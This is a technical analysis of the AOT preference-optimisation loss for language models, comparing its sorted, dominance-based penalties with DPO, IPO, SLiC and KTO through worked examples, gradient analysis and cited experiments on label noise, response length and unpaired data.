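Least squares has an average of zero only when $U$ is an exact copy of $V$ shifted up by $\beta$, so it does not measure dominance. With $\beta = 1$, differences of 1, 5 and 9 have a mean loss of 26.7, although dominance holds at every rank, while an untrained policy, with differences of 0, has a loss of 1. Melnyk and colleagues acknowledge that least squares is not a convex relaxation of the 0-1 penalty and include it because earlier work had used it for classification and preference training.

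### Almost stochastic dominance

Melnyk and colleagues motivate their penalties with the literature on "almost" stochastic dominance, which arose because exact dominance is hard to establish: a sample cannot rule out a violation far out in the tails. Del Barrio and colleagues note that the most powerful test for exact dominance randomly declares dominance at a fixed rate, regardless of the data. They proposed measuring how much of the gap between two distributions violates dominance. Their index divides the squared hinge penalty by the squared Wasserstein-2 distance. It is 0 under dominance and 1 when dominance holds in reverse.

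An older index, which Leshno and Levy introduced in 2002, uses plain areas instead of squares. In the earlier four-value example, the sorted differences were −4, 2, 3 and 7. The violation is 4/16 = 0.25 of the total by area and 16/78 ≈ 0.21 by squares.

Müller and Wiesel instead divide the violation by the gains that compensate for it, which here gives 4/12, or 1/3. If this ratio is at most $\gamma$, every utility function whose slope stays between $\gamma$ and 1 favours the higher side. With $\gamma = 1/3$, anyone who never values an extra unit more than three times as much at one point on the scale as at another will accept the chosen list, despite its worst value. This excludes the person who cared only about avoiding values below −4, because their utility function jumps. The condition is exact dominance at $\gamma = 0$ and only a comparison of means at $\gamma = 1$.

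These measures can differ widely for the same violation. For example, del Barrio and colleagues compare a normal distribution with mean 0.697 and standard deviation 1.5 to a standard normal. The wider distribution is lower at about 8% of percentiles, but the violation is 2.6% of the compensating gain, and the squared violation is 1% of the total squared distance.

*Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (2024), which shares several researchers with the AOT paper, extends the violation ratio to other penalties and to several scores at once. Müller and Wiesel warn against using such ratios to rank distributions. In their counterexample, the squared index is 1/11 between the first and second distributions and between the second and third, but 1/6 between the first and third. With a threshold of 1/10, the third almost dominates the second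 and the second almost dominates the first, but the third does not almost dominate the first. This could mislead someone ranking several trained models, but it doesn't affect AOT's training because AOT compares only two distributions at a time.

AOT's loss also has no denominator, unlike all these indices. With a bare hinge or squared hinge, it would penalise violations but give no credit for gains elsewhere. A policy could then get a perfect score without changing.

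### The reference policy already satisfies dominance

Before training, both requirements hold with equality, so every sorted difference is zero and the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \varepsilon = h'(0)\;\nabla_\theta\,\big(\text{mean of } U - \text{mean of } V\big).$$

The squared hinge without a gap has $h(0) = 0$ and $h'(0) = 0$, so the loss is already at its minimum, the gradient vanishes, and training never starts. The plain hinge has a kink at zero, where common software sets the slope to 0, with the same result. The model can therefore learn only if the penalty requires more than dominance. In the squared hinge and least squares, the gap adds this requirement and gives a slope of $-2\beta$ at zero. The logistic penalty adds it through its slope of $-\beta/2$ at zero.

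The formula also shows that every penalty with a negative slope at zero pushes the model in the same direction at first, widening the gap between the two means. Quantiles only start to matter once the differences spread out.

The same condition appears in research on pairwise losses. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) grouped DPO and several related methods into one family that applies a convex function to $\beta$ times the log-ratio difference within each pair. They required this function to have a negative slope at zero, so that its minimum lies at a positive difference. Melnyk and colleagues make looser formal assumptions, which allow the squared hinge without a gap. But they warn that without the gap, this penalty could leave a policy with small violations and no quantile better than the baseline, so they add the gap to give it a slope at zero.

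One of their theorems also assumes that some available policy achieves dominance. This assumption is redundant because the available policies include the reference policy, which always achieves dominance.

### After dominance is reached

The penalties behave most differently at ranks where the chosen side is already ahead. Under the squared hinge, the push ends once the difference reaches $\beta$. Least squares reverses it beyond that point. The logistic slope,

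$$h'(x) = -\frac{\beta}{1+e^{\beta x}},$$

weakens as the difference grows but never reaches zero.

Tang and colleagues show what this can lead to in a toy problem where a judge always ranks three responses in the same order. The logistic loss keeps raising the probability of the best response towards 1, while the hinge and squared losses stop well short. They add that real preferences are almost never so consistent, and that the logistic loss behaves reasonably well in practice.

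This reassurance does not apply to unpaired AOT. Suppose that a judge sees the same two responses many times and prefers A to B in 80% of cases. Under DPO, the loss is lowest when A's log-ratio exceeds B's by $\log(4)/\beta$, because the 20% of pairs that favour B add more loss as the gap grows. Unpaired AOT sorts the chosen and rejected log-ratios before comparing them. If A has the higher log-ratio, the chosen list is 80% A and 20% B, and the rejected list is 20% A and 80% B. Sorting matches B with B in the bottom fifth, A with A in the top fifth, and chosen A with rejected B in between. No rank is in the wrong order, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Paired AOT still limits the gap in the simplest case, where the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, because a fifth of its sorted differences are then negative.

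Label smoothing would give the logistic penalty a minimum at a finite difference. It mixes in a share $s$ of the penalty for the opposite order, which puts the minimum at $\log((1-s)/s)/\beta$, or about 220 for $s = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.01$. Melnyk and colleagues' published code includes this option.

### Two meanings of β

In the logistic penalty, $\beta$ scales the difference, so if $\beta$ is divided by ten, a difference has to be ten times as large to have the same effect. In AOT's squared hinge and least squares penalties, $\beta$ is the target gap. Lowering $\beta$ therefore makes the logistic penalty keep widening the gap for longer, while the other two stop widening it sooner.

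Other work sets the target gap to $1/\beta$ instead of $\beta$. Tang and colleagues write the squared loss as $(\beta x - 1)^2$, which has its minimum at $x = 1/\beta$. Hugging Face likewise describes $\beta$ in TRL's pairwise hinge loss as the reciprocal of the margin. With $\beta = 0.01$, the target gap is 0.01 under AOT's convention and 100 under theirs. TRL's AOT options have no documented setting for the penalty, so trying another one would mean changing the code.

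### Was the penalty comparison fair?

Melnyk and colleagues trained AOT with the logistic, squared hinge and least-squares penalties and scored the results on AlpacaEval, with Llama-3-70B as the judge. The logistic penalty did best. All three runs used $\beta = 0.01$, which has very different effects:

| Penalty at $\beta = 0.01$ | Loss before training | Slope at −2 | Slope at 0 | Slope at 2 | Slope at 100 |
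|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared hinge | 0.0001 | −4.02 | −0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic | 0.693 | −0.00505 | −0.005 | −0.00495 | −0.0027 |
| Least squares | 0.0001 | −4.02 | −0.02 | 3.98 | 200 |

A difference of 0.01 in log-ratios corresponds to a 1% change in relative probability. The squared hinge gives no reward for a larger difference, and least squares penalises it. The logistic loss still pushes with more than half its initial strength when the difference reaches 100. Differences of this size are plausible, since Melnyk and colleagues plot the log-ratios of their trained models on an axis that reaches down to −1000.

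Training used a version of Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. This largely cancels any constant factor in the loss, so the absolute sizes of the slopes matter less. The policies trained with the squared hinge may have moved well past the 0.01 gap, since Adam's early steps are about as large for a small gradient as for a big one and the loss does not penalise overshooting.

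Since $(g-x)^2 = g^2(1-x/g)^2$, a squared loss with a gap of $g = 0.01$ is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to one with $\beta = 100$ in Tang and colleagues' convention. The experiment therefore compared a logistic loss at $\beta = 0.01$ with squared losses at $\beta = 100$, near opposite ends of the useful range.

When Tang and colleagues tuned $\beta$ separately for each loss, most of the advantage of any one penalty disappeared. They trained summarisation models with six pairwise losses, including the logistic, squared and squared hinge losses, and scored them with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. The squared and squared hinge losses did best with $\beta$ near 1, and most of the others with $\beta$ near 10. The losses had similar best scores, reached at similar distances from the starting policy. In a second evaluation, where the language model PaLM-2 judged 2,000 summaries,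 the losses were again roughly on par and the choice of $\beta$ mattered more. None of these losses sorted the batch, so the results are only indirect evidence about AOT. The best setting also depends on the task and the training run. With a logistic loss and $\beta = 0.01$, Tang and colleagues' models easily drifted too far and lost quality, whereas Melnyk and colleagues chose that value because higher ones scored worse.

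The AOT experiments offer weak evidence that least squares is not the problem. IPO, a pairwise method with a least-squares loss, averaged 45.7 on the same benchmark over four runs, against 39.2 for DPO. Melnyk and colleagues built on Hugging Face's TRL library, which defines IPO's $\beta$ as the reciprocal of the target gap and averages log-probabilities over tokens. If they used that loss with their default of 0.01, the target was far too large for training to reach, so the loss kept pushing the gap wider throughout training.

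The logistic penalty probably won because it was the only one set up to keep raising chosen rewards relative to rejected ones. At $\beta = 0.01$ it is also the least sensitive to dominance, since a rank where the chosen reward is 2 behind gets only 2% more weight than one where it is 2 ahead. A fairer test would tune the gap for the squared hinge and least squares from 0.01 up to several hundred, tune the logistic scale over a similar range, and compare the best setting of each over several random seeds.

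## How does the loss differ from DPO?

DPO and AOT can apply the same penalty to the same log-ratios. DPO compares each chosen response with the rejected response to the same prompt, while AOT sorts both lists first. For a batch of $n$ pairs and any convex penalty $h$, this puts the AOT loss between two other quantities:

$$h\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(u_i - v_i)\Big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} h\big(u_{(i)} - v_{(i)}\big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} h(u_i - v_i)$$

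The right-hand side is the loss on the original pairs, which is the DPO loss when $h$ is logistic. It can't be lower than the AOT loss because sorting gives the lowest loss of any matching, and the original pairing is one such matching. The left-hand side is the penalty on the mean difference, and this lower bound follows from convexity alone. The same bounds hold for both versions of AOT, because a pair's policy margin minus its reference margin equals its chosen log-ratio minus its rejected log-ratio.

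In the three-pair batch used earlier, with $\beta = 1$, the lower bound is 0.093, the unpaired AOT loss 0.101, the paired AOT loss 0.456 and the DPO loss 0.717.

AOT is identical to DPO when it has only one pair to sort. Assuming each GPU sorts its own values, a developer who selects AOT but can fit only one pair on each GPU is therefore running DPO.

The two methods also take the same first step, because the initial gradient depends only on the two means. After that, $\beta$ determines how quickly they diverge. The logistic weight on a difference $x$ changes by at most a fraction $\beta|x|/2$ of its starting value. At $\beta = 0.01$, every weight stays within 10% of its starting value for differences of up to 20, but at TRL's default of 0.1, this holds only for differences of up to 2.

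A low DPO loss guarantees a low AOT loss, but the DPO loss can be high even when the AOT loss is low. In the earlier example with 100 prompts, the policy ordered the two responses wrongly on 99 prompts, yet the sorted chosen values were 0.5 higher than the sorted rejected values at every rank. With $\beta = 1$, the unpaired AOT loss is 0.474 and the DPO loss is 0.964. If every log-ratio were ten times as large, the AOT loss would fall to 0.007 and the DPO loss would rise to 4.96.

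### IPO and SLiC

Other pairwise methods fit the same scheme with different penalties, as Melnyk and colleagues point out.

| Penalty | On the original pairs | On sorted values |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | DPO | AOT as usually run |
| Hinge | SLiC | AOT with a hinge |
| Least squares | IPO | AOT with least squares |

SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) came before DPO. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, counts it as the first modern method of this kind, though it never caught on. Hugging Face credits the log-ratio version to a later method, RSO. The hinge loss is linear below its target gap, so every matching has the same loss as long as all differences within pairs stay below that gap. With a gap of 10, all six matchings of the three-pair batch have a loss of 7.67. With a gap of 100, which corresponds to $\beta = 0.01$ in TRL's hinge loss, sorting would change nothing until some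 difference within a pair passed 100.

For IPO (Identity Preference Optimization), the effect of sorting has an exact formula. Writing $d_i = u_i - v_i$ and $\bar d$ for the mean difference,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\beta - d_i)^2 = (\beta - \bar d)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(u) + \operatorname{Var}(v) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(u,v).$$

Sorting maximises the covariance and leaves the other terms on the right unchanged. In the three-pair batch, this reduces the variance of the differences from 9.56 to 0.22. IPO penalises a policy for separating some pairs more than others, whereas the sorted version does so only when the two distributions also differ in shape.

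### Does pairwise training miss the distribution?

Minimising the DPO loss minimises an upper bound on the AOT loss, so the AOT paper's claim that pairwise training misses the distribution is also wrong as a statement about the objective. The logistic penalty is at least $\log 2$ at every rank where dominance fails, so with a DPO loss of 0.07, dominance can fail at no more than about a tenth of the ranks.

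*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) includes a lemma showing that if the values for one side dominate those for the other on every prompt, they also dominate after pooling across prompts, because the share of pooled values above any threshold is an average of the shares for individual prompts. This requires each prompt to have the same weight in both pools, as it does in paired data. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) concerns reward models that assign each response a distribution of scores. Moving probability from any score to the next higher one never worsens the pairwise objective for a chosen response, and moving it to the next lower one never worsens it for a rejected response. Pairwise training therefore favours a shift of the whole distribution, although it never compares quantiles.

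The claim is true in a narrower sense. Two policies can have the same DPO loss even if only one satisfies dominance, because DPO limits the total error but not where in the pooled distribution it falls. In the earlier two-prompt example, lowering both log-ratios for one prompt by 6 broke dominance in the unpaired version. That change does not affect the differences within pairs, so the DPO loss stays at 1.067 (with $\beta = 1$), while the unpaired AOT loss rises from 0.220 to 1.067.

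How much this matters depends on how low the loss gets. A DPO loss of 0.5 is compatible with violations at 72% of ranks, and at $\beta = 0.01$ the loss can stay near 0.69 for much of training, where the bound rules out almost nothing. Melnyk and colleagues plotted the quantiles of trained models on held-out pairs and described a larger gap between chosen and rejected rewards under AOT than under DPO or KTO, but they did not report that DPO had failed to produce dominance.

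### Where the gradient goes

DPO's gradient is a sum over pairs, each weighted by a constant times $\sigma(\beta(v_i - u_i))$. Both responses in a pair get the same weight, which pushes the chosen one up and the rejected one down. Unpaired AOT uses the same formula but pairs chosen and rejected responses by reward rank, so the two responses to a prompt can get different weights. The table shows all three methods on the three-pair batch with $\beta = 1$.

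| Pair | Log-ratios (chosen, rejected) | DPO | Unpaired AOT, chosen | Unpaired AOT, rejected | Paired AOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 2 | 0.018 | 0.047 | 0.119 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.047 | 0.007 or 0.047 |
| 3 | 4, −1 | 0.007 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.047 or 0.007 |

DPO puts 97% of its weight on pair 2, the only pair in the wrong order. Unpaired AOT gives that pair 29%, slightly less than an equal share. It also pushes down pair 2's rejected response less than the other two rejected responses, because that response has the highest log-ratio of the three and sorting matches it with the highest chosen log-ratio.

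Paired AOT does something odder. It gives 93% of the weight to pair 1, which the policy already has in the right order and whose margin has grown from 0 to 4. The reason is that 4 is the largest policy margin in the batch, and it still falls short of the largest reference margin, which is 5. That 5 belongs to pair 2, whose own margin has shrunk to 3. (Pairs 2 and 3 have equal policy margins, so the order in which the program happens to sort them decides which gets 0.047.)

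At $\beta = 0.01$ these contrasts almost vanish. DPO's weights are 0.490, 0.505 and 0.488, and the unpaired AOT weights on the sorted pairs are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.493.

### Wrong labels and real errors

DPO's focus on pair 2 is useful if the label is right, because it helps correct a real error in the policy that AOT may leave in place. But if the judge marked the worse response as chosen, nearly all of DPO's update trains the policy to repeat the judge's mistake.

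When a pair is mislabelled, AOT still raises the response wrongly marked as chosen and lowers the other, but without the extra weight. The effect is clearest in the earlier case of two responses that appear together many times, with a fifth of the labels favouring B over A. Unpaired AOT matches some responses with themselves, and the gradients of those terms cancel exactly. The remaining three fifths of the terms match chosen A with rejected B, so if the labels favouring B are wrong, AOT trains as though all the labels were clean.

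AOT's behaviour is better if the minority labels are mistakes. If a fifth of judges really prefer B, DPO is right to stop at a finite gap, and AOT makes the model overconfident. The labels look the same in both cases. In real datasets most responses appear only once, so the cancellation would have to occur between different responses with similar log-ratios and would be far less exact.

The best evidence on label noise comes from RW-DPO, a method that reduces the weight of suspicious pairs without sorting. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons after randomly flipping some labels. RW-DPO first trains with DPO, then lowers the weight of pairs that the trained policy clearly contradicts, and trains again. A reward model compared each policy's responses with those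 of a DPO policy trained on the unflipped labels, so a score of 50 means the two policies are equally good.

| Labels flipped | DPO | RW-DPO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0 | 52.8 | 53.8 |
| 10% | 45.9 | 53.4 | 53.7 |
| 20% | 41.7 | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| 30% | 34.5 | 55.1 | 54.0 |

These results support the idea that training should not weight every pair equally, but they give weaker support for ignoring misordered pairs in particular. RW-DPO found only about 30% of the flipped labels, and at most half the pairs it flagged were flipped. PLC-DPO, a rival method that moves part of each pair's weight onto the opposite label, did just as well, although its corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance. Both methods also beat DPO when nobody had flipped any labels. This may be because UltraFeedback contains errors of its own, or because some of the benefit has nothing to do with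 finding wrong labels.

Luo and colleagues did not test AOT, and there are two reasons to doubt that it would do as well. First, they used $\beta = 0.01$, where DPO weights pairs almost equally unless the differences are large. Much of the damage may therefore have come from the direction in which the flipped pairs pushed the policy, and sorting does not reverse that direction. Second, RW-DPO needs a trained policy before its disagreements with the labels are informative, and its flags became more precise after a second pass through the data. AOT starts rematching responses as soon as the log-ratios separate, when the policy's disagreement with a label is weak evidence that the label is wrong.

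There is also a limit on how well any method can detect wrong labels. Suppose that 10% of labels are wrong and the policy's rewards are exactly right. If those rewards, multiplied by $\beta$, favour the rejected response by 2, the label is wrong only 45% of the time, because judges also often honestly prefer the response with the lower reward. Luo and colleagues proved that recovering every flipped label from one annotation per pair requires reward differences that grow with the logarithm of the dataset's size.

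Random label flips are easier to handle than systematic ones. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) also tested flips that depended on response length and created a bias towards shorter answers. Once the flip rate reached 20%, Dr. DPO, a method designed for noisy labels, did worse than plain DPO. Systematic errors like these would also be hard for AOT to handle, because they would shift the whole chosen distribution in the same direction and sorting would not cancel them out.

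### Sorting and response length

A response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so longer responses tend to have log-ratios further from zero. Sorting by log-ratio may then amount to sorting by length.

For example, suppose training lowers the log-probability of each chosen token by 0.05 and each rejected token by 0.06. One prompt has a chosen response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 1,000, and the other has the reverse. The chosen log-ratios are −5 and −50, and the rejected ones are −60 and −6. DPO compares −5 with −60 and −50 with −6, so the model appears to strongly favor the rejected response in the second pair, even though every chosen token lost less log-probability than every rejected one. Sorting compares the two long responses (−50 and −60) and the two short ones (−5 and −6), and both comparisons favor the chosen response. The effect is visible even at $\beta = 0.01$, where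 DPO's weights are 0.37 and 0.61 and AOT's are 0.48 and 0.50.

Sorting removes a distortion in this example only because the chosen and rejected responses both lose probability. That often happens. Hugging Face notes that DPO usually works by suppressing rejected responses rather than promoting chosen ones, and Lambert describes both falling together. If each chosen token gained 0.01 instead, the chosen log-ratios would be 1 and 10. Sorting would then match the short chosen response with the long rejected one, and the long chosen response with the short rejected one.

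Length affects paired AOT differently, because margins are differences between the log-probabilities of whole responses. If training has not changed the order of the margins in a batch, sorting matches every pair with itself and the paired AOT loss equals the DPO loss. Differences in length can make that order hard to change. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* that, for the middle half of pairs in UltraFeedback data generated with Llama-3-8B, the chosen response ranged from 67 tokens shorter than the rejected one to 31 tokens longer. If each token lowers the log-probability by about half a unit, length alone would separate neighbouring margins in a batch of eight by roughly ten units or more. Training would have to move margins by about that much before the paired AOT loss differed from the DPO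 loss.

There is little direct evidence on length. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on HelpSteer2 with many losses and measured the length of its answers on AlpacaEval 2. The average rose from 1,899 to 1,945 under DPO and to 1,924 under AOT. A difference of about 1% between single runs could easily be chance, and they did not report whether sorting had matched responses of similar length. Logging the token counts of the matched responses would show this with little extra work. Running AOT with log-ratios divided by token count would show whether length accounts for any of AOT's effect.

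### Optimal transport for other purposes

Li and colleagues' own method, OTPO, also uses optimal transport, but only between the two responses in a pair, never across prompts. DPO gives every token the same weight, even tokens that have little to do with the question. OTPO measures the distance between the model's internal representations of each chosen token and each rejected token, then matches the two sets in a way that keeps the total distance small. Tokens with close counterparts in the other response get more weight, on the theory that material common to both answers is more likely to bear on the question. OTPO then scales the weights so that each response's weights add up to the length of the shorter response, and puts them into the ordinary DPO loss.

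Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on UltraFeedback, reached a length-controlled win rate of 53.4% on AlpacaEval 2 with OTPO and 48.1% with DPO. Most of that gain seems to come from giving both responses the same total weight, because the win rate was still 52.6% when Li and colleagues dropped the transport step and only scaled down every token in the longer response.

*PLOT* (Zhu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies optimal transport to the vocabulary. It counts how often each token appears in chosen and rejected responses, turns the difference into a target distribution, and adds a term to the training loss that pulls the model's output distribution towards that target. The term is a Wasserstein-1 distance, so unlike AOT's cost, it makes two distributions more alike. The distance between two tokens is the difference between the lengths of their embedding vectors. This makes the calculation one-dimensional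 and fast, but it is a crude measure of meaning, because two unrelated tokens whose vectors have the same length are at distance zero.

PLOT's extra term can be added to other losses, and Zhu and colleagues tried it with several, including DPO and AOT. Adding it to DPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reduced the success rate of one type of jailbreak attack from 25.8% to 16.9%. Their AOT runs may have used DPO, because they trained with a total batch size of 4 on four GPUs. If each GPU held one pair and sorted only its own values, the sorting had no effect.

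### Other losses based on dominance

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses stochastic dominance, though not for language models. It infers rewards from an expert's behaviour by penalising violations of dominance between the expert's returns and those of a learned policy.

The language-model method most similar to AOT is Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi et al., 2026) applies to harmful outputs. An existing method, Safe RLHF, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, called the cost, and limits the policy's average cost. RAD instead compares the whole distribution of the policy's costs with that of the reference policy. It uses a separate model to score responses sampled during training, whereas AOT uses log-ratios on a fixed dataset. Because a sampled cost is not differentiable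 with respect to the policy's parameters, RAD uses a policy-gradient method with a smoothed form of optimal transport.

Its constraint is weaker than the name suggests. RAD requires

$$\int_0^1 \max\big(0,\; Q_{\text{ref}}(p) - Q_{\theta}(p)\big)\, dp \;\ge\; \kappa,$$

where $Q_{\text{ref}}$ and $Q_\theta$ are the cost quantiles of the reference policy and the trained one. This sets a minimum for the total improvement and does not penalise quantiles that get worse. Suppose that four responses from the reference policy all have a cost of 0, and four from the trained policy have costs of −20, −20, −20 and 20. The integral is 15, which satisfies the value of $\kappa = 10$ used in the experiments, even though the worst response is now much more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees depend on such reversals disappearing, and say that they typically do as training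 converges.

RAD can also give some quantiles more weight than others. If all the weight were on the worst quarter, the policy in this example would fail the constraint. With Qwen2.5-3B, the cost model judged 93% of Safe RLHF's responses safe, compared with 92% for RAD with equal weights and 97% for RAD with the weight on the most harmful tail. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts from outside the training data, GPT-4o-mini preferred the equal-weight version in 38% of comparisons and Safe RLHF in 40%. A version whose weights rise exponentially towards the tail won 28% and lost 20%, with the rest tied.

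In RAD's results, plain dominance did no better than a limit on the average, and the gains came from emphasising the tail. AOT's loss weights every rank equally. Multiplying each sorted term by a weight that depends on its rank would be a small change to the code and is worth testing.

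## What changes when chosen and rejected responses answer different prompts?

User feedback rarely comes in pairs. A user who gives an answer a thumbs-down has judged only that answer, and usually nobody has written a better answer to the same prompt. DPO cannot train on such data, but the unpaired version of AOT can.

Melnyk and colleagues made two unpaired datasets from HelpSteer, which has around 35,000 samples, and BeaverTails, a safety dataset with over 300,000. Each response has scores on several attributes, such as safety or helpfulness. They added up each response's scores and split each dataset at the median total, with the higher-scoring responses in the chosen pool and the rest in the rejected pool.

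Adding the attribute scores lets a high score on one offset a low score on another. The median is calculated across the whole dataset rather than for each prompt, so the best available answer to a hard prompt can end up in the rejected pool, while a mediocre answer to an easy prompt ends up in the chosen one.

### The prompt term no longer cancels

In the derivation of DPO, the prompt term $\log Z(x)$ cancels because both responses in a pair share it. When a chosen response answers prompt $x_+$ and a rejected one answers prompt $x_-$, the difference in reward is

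$$\frac{r_+ - r_-}{\beta} = (u - v) + \big(\log Z(x_+) - \log Z(x_-)\big),$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the two log-ratios. AOT uses only the first bracket.

When chosen and rejected responses answer different prompts, dominance in log-ratios does not imply dominance in rewards. Suppose $\beta = 1$, a chosen response has a log-ratio of 2 on a prompt with $\log Z = 0$, and a rejected response has a log-ratio of 1 on a prompt with $\log Z = 5$. The chosen response has the higher log-ratio, but adding $\log Z$ gives it a reward of 2 and the rejected response a reward of 6.

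If both pools use the same prompts, $\log Z$ drops out of the difference in means because its average is equal on both sides, but it can still change how their quantiles compare. In the earlier two-prompt example, the chosen log-ratios were 1 and 5 and the rejected ones were 3 and 0, so the chosen side dominated. If $\log Z$ is 0 for the first prompt and 10 for the second, the chosen rewards are 1 and 15 and the rejected rewards are 3 and 10, so dominance fails because the lowest chosen reward is below the lowest rejected one.

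### The prompt term as a baseline

AOT is arguably right to leave the term out. $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference policy's own responses, so $\log Z(x)$ is high for prompts on which the reference already does well. Adding one point to the reward of every response to a prompt raises $\log Z(x)$ by $1/\beta$ and leaves the log-ratios unchanged. A log-ratio thus measures how far a response beats what is normal for its prompt. In the example above, the chosen response has a reward of 2 against a baseline of 0, while the rejected response has a reward of 6 against a baseline of 5, so the chosen response beats its baseline by more. This relative measure is the relevant one because a policy can only move probability between responses to the same prompt.

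The reply is strongest when the labels come from comparing responses to the same prompt. Reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences, so these comparisons can't determine how rewards on one prompt compare with rewards on another. Setting $\log Z$ to zero for every prompt is then as good a convention as any, and "dominance in rewards" has no definite meaning without a convention.

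It is much weaker for HelpSteer and BeaverTails, where the median split applies one scale to every prompt. A label there depends on the response's absolute score, but the log-ratio can reflect only how good the response is relative to others for the same prompt. Because probabilities sum to one, the average of $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the reference's own responses is 1, so the average log-ratio is at most zero. If the reference answers some prompt so well that all its responses are labeled chosen, no policy can raise their average log-ratio above zero. A policy reaches that maximum by matching the reference on that prompt, but the loss keeps pushing the log-ratios up.

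### When the pools contain different kinds of prompt

*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a deployed model that writes well and codes badly. Its thumbs-up data would consist mostly of writing prompts and its thumbs-down data mostly of coding prompts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that users send 100 prompts of each kind, approve of 90 writing answers and 30 coding answers, and reject the rest. Writing then makes up 75% of the chosen pool and 12.5% of the rejected pool.

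When chosen and rejected responses answer different prompts, a policy can satisfy dominance without learning what a good answer looks like. In an extreme case, every chosen response is writing and every rejected one is code. If training leaves the log-ratios of the writing responses at 0 and lowers those of the rejected code to −3, the chosen log-ratios are 3 higher at every quantile. The probability taken from the rejected code has to go to other answers to the same coding prompts, but no chosen example indicates which, so those answers could be worse. With paired data, each coding prompt has both a chosen and a rejected response, so lowering the log-ratios of all code equally would create no gap between them.

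Jung and colleagues tested the effect of this mismatch by training StableLM-2-1.6B on chosen responses from one part of UltraFeedback (ShareGPT conversations) and rejected responses from another (FLAN tasks). They varied the share of the data made up of prompts with both kinds of response. When that share was 25%, about seven in eight FLAN examples were rejections, and the models trained with KTO and with a simple classifier loss both did worse on FLAN prompts than the starting model, as judged by GPT-4. A version that corrected for the difference in prompts did better than the starting model.

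They did not test AOT, but nothing in its loss would prevent the same failure. AOT sorts responses only by their log-ratios, so it can match a poem with a Python function. The median split alone may produce this kind of mismatch. When Jung and colleagues applied a fixed cut-off to the helpfulness scores of GPT-3.5's answers in UltraFeedback, FLAN and question-answering tasks had a much lower share of good labels than open-ended chat.

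### KTO's reference point

KTO compares each response with a single reference point $z_0$ instead of with another response. With its two class weights at their default of 1, the loss is

$$1 - \sigma\big(\beta(u - z_0)\big) \;\text{ for a chosen response}, \qquad 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - v)\big) \;\text{ for a rejected one.}$$

The design comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, define $z_0$ as the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy on the prompt in question. (Melnyk and colleagues' description of KTO, in which each response competes with the average of the opposite pool, does not match this loss.)

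In this exact form, the reference point would remove the $\log Z$ problem. At the optimal policy, the KL divergence equals the average reward of the policy's own responses divided by $\beta$, minus $\log Z(x)$. Subtracting it from a response's log-ratio cancels $\log Z(x)$ and leaves

$$u - z_0 = \frac{r(x,y) - \text{average reward of the policy's responses to } x}{\beta}.$$

KTO would then ask whether a response is better than what the policy normally produces for that prompt.

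The practical version loses this property because it uses one estimate of $z_0$ for the whole batch, which cannot correct for differences between prompts. Sampling from the policy is slow, so KTO pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, averages the resulting log-ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero. The estimate still seems useful. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed $z_0$ from a 7-billion-parameter model's training, its score fell by 4.0 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 3.6 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The estimate also depends on the batch, and Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* documentation recommends at least four examples per step.

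Unpaired AOT also differs from KTO in that its loss depends only on differences between log-ratios, so it doesn't change if they all fall by the same amount. With $\beta = 0.1$, the AOT loss is 0.127 when one chosen response has a log-ratio of −10 and one rejected response has −30, and it is the same when they have 10 and −10. With $z_0 = 0$, the average KTO loss is 0.389 in the first case and 0.269 in the second, because KTO penalises a chosen response for becoming less likely than it was at the start.

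KTO also gives the worst violations less weight, whereas AOT gives them more. With $\beta = 1$, a chosen response 5 units below $z_0$ gets less than 3% of the weight in KTO's gradient that it would get at $z_0$. In AOT, a chosen response 5 units below its partner gets almost twice the weight of one level with its partner. Ethayarajh and colleagues see KTO's behaviour as protection against wrong labels, but acknowledge that it can also make the model ignore examples that are hard but important. It is a drawback for dominance, which usually fails at the lowest chosen log-ratios. On benchmarks, however, KTO's flatter penalty did better. Replacing it with the logarithmic penalty used in DPO and AOT, with the rest of KTO unchanged, lowered its score by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BIG-Bench Hard.

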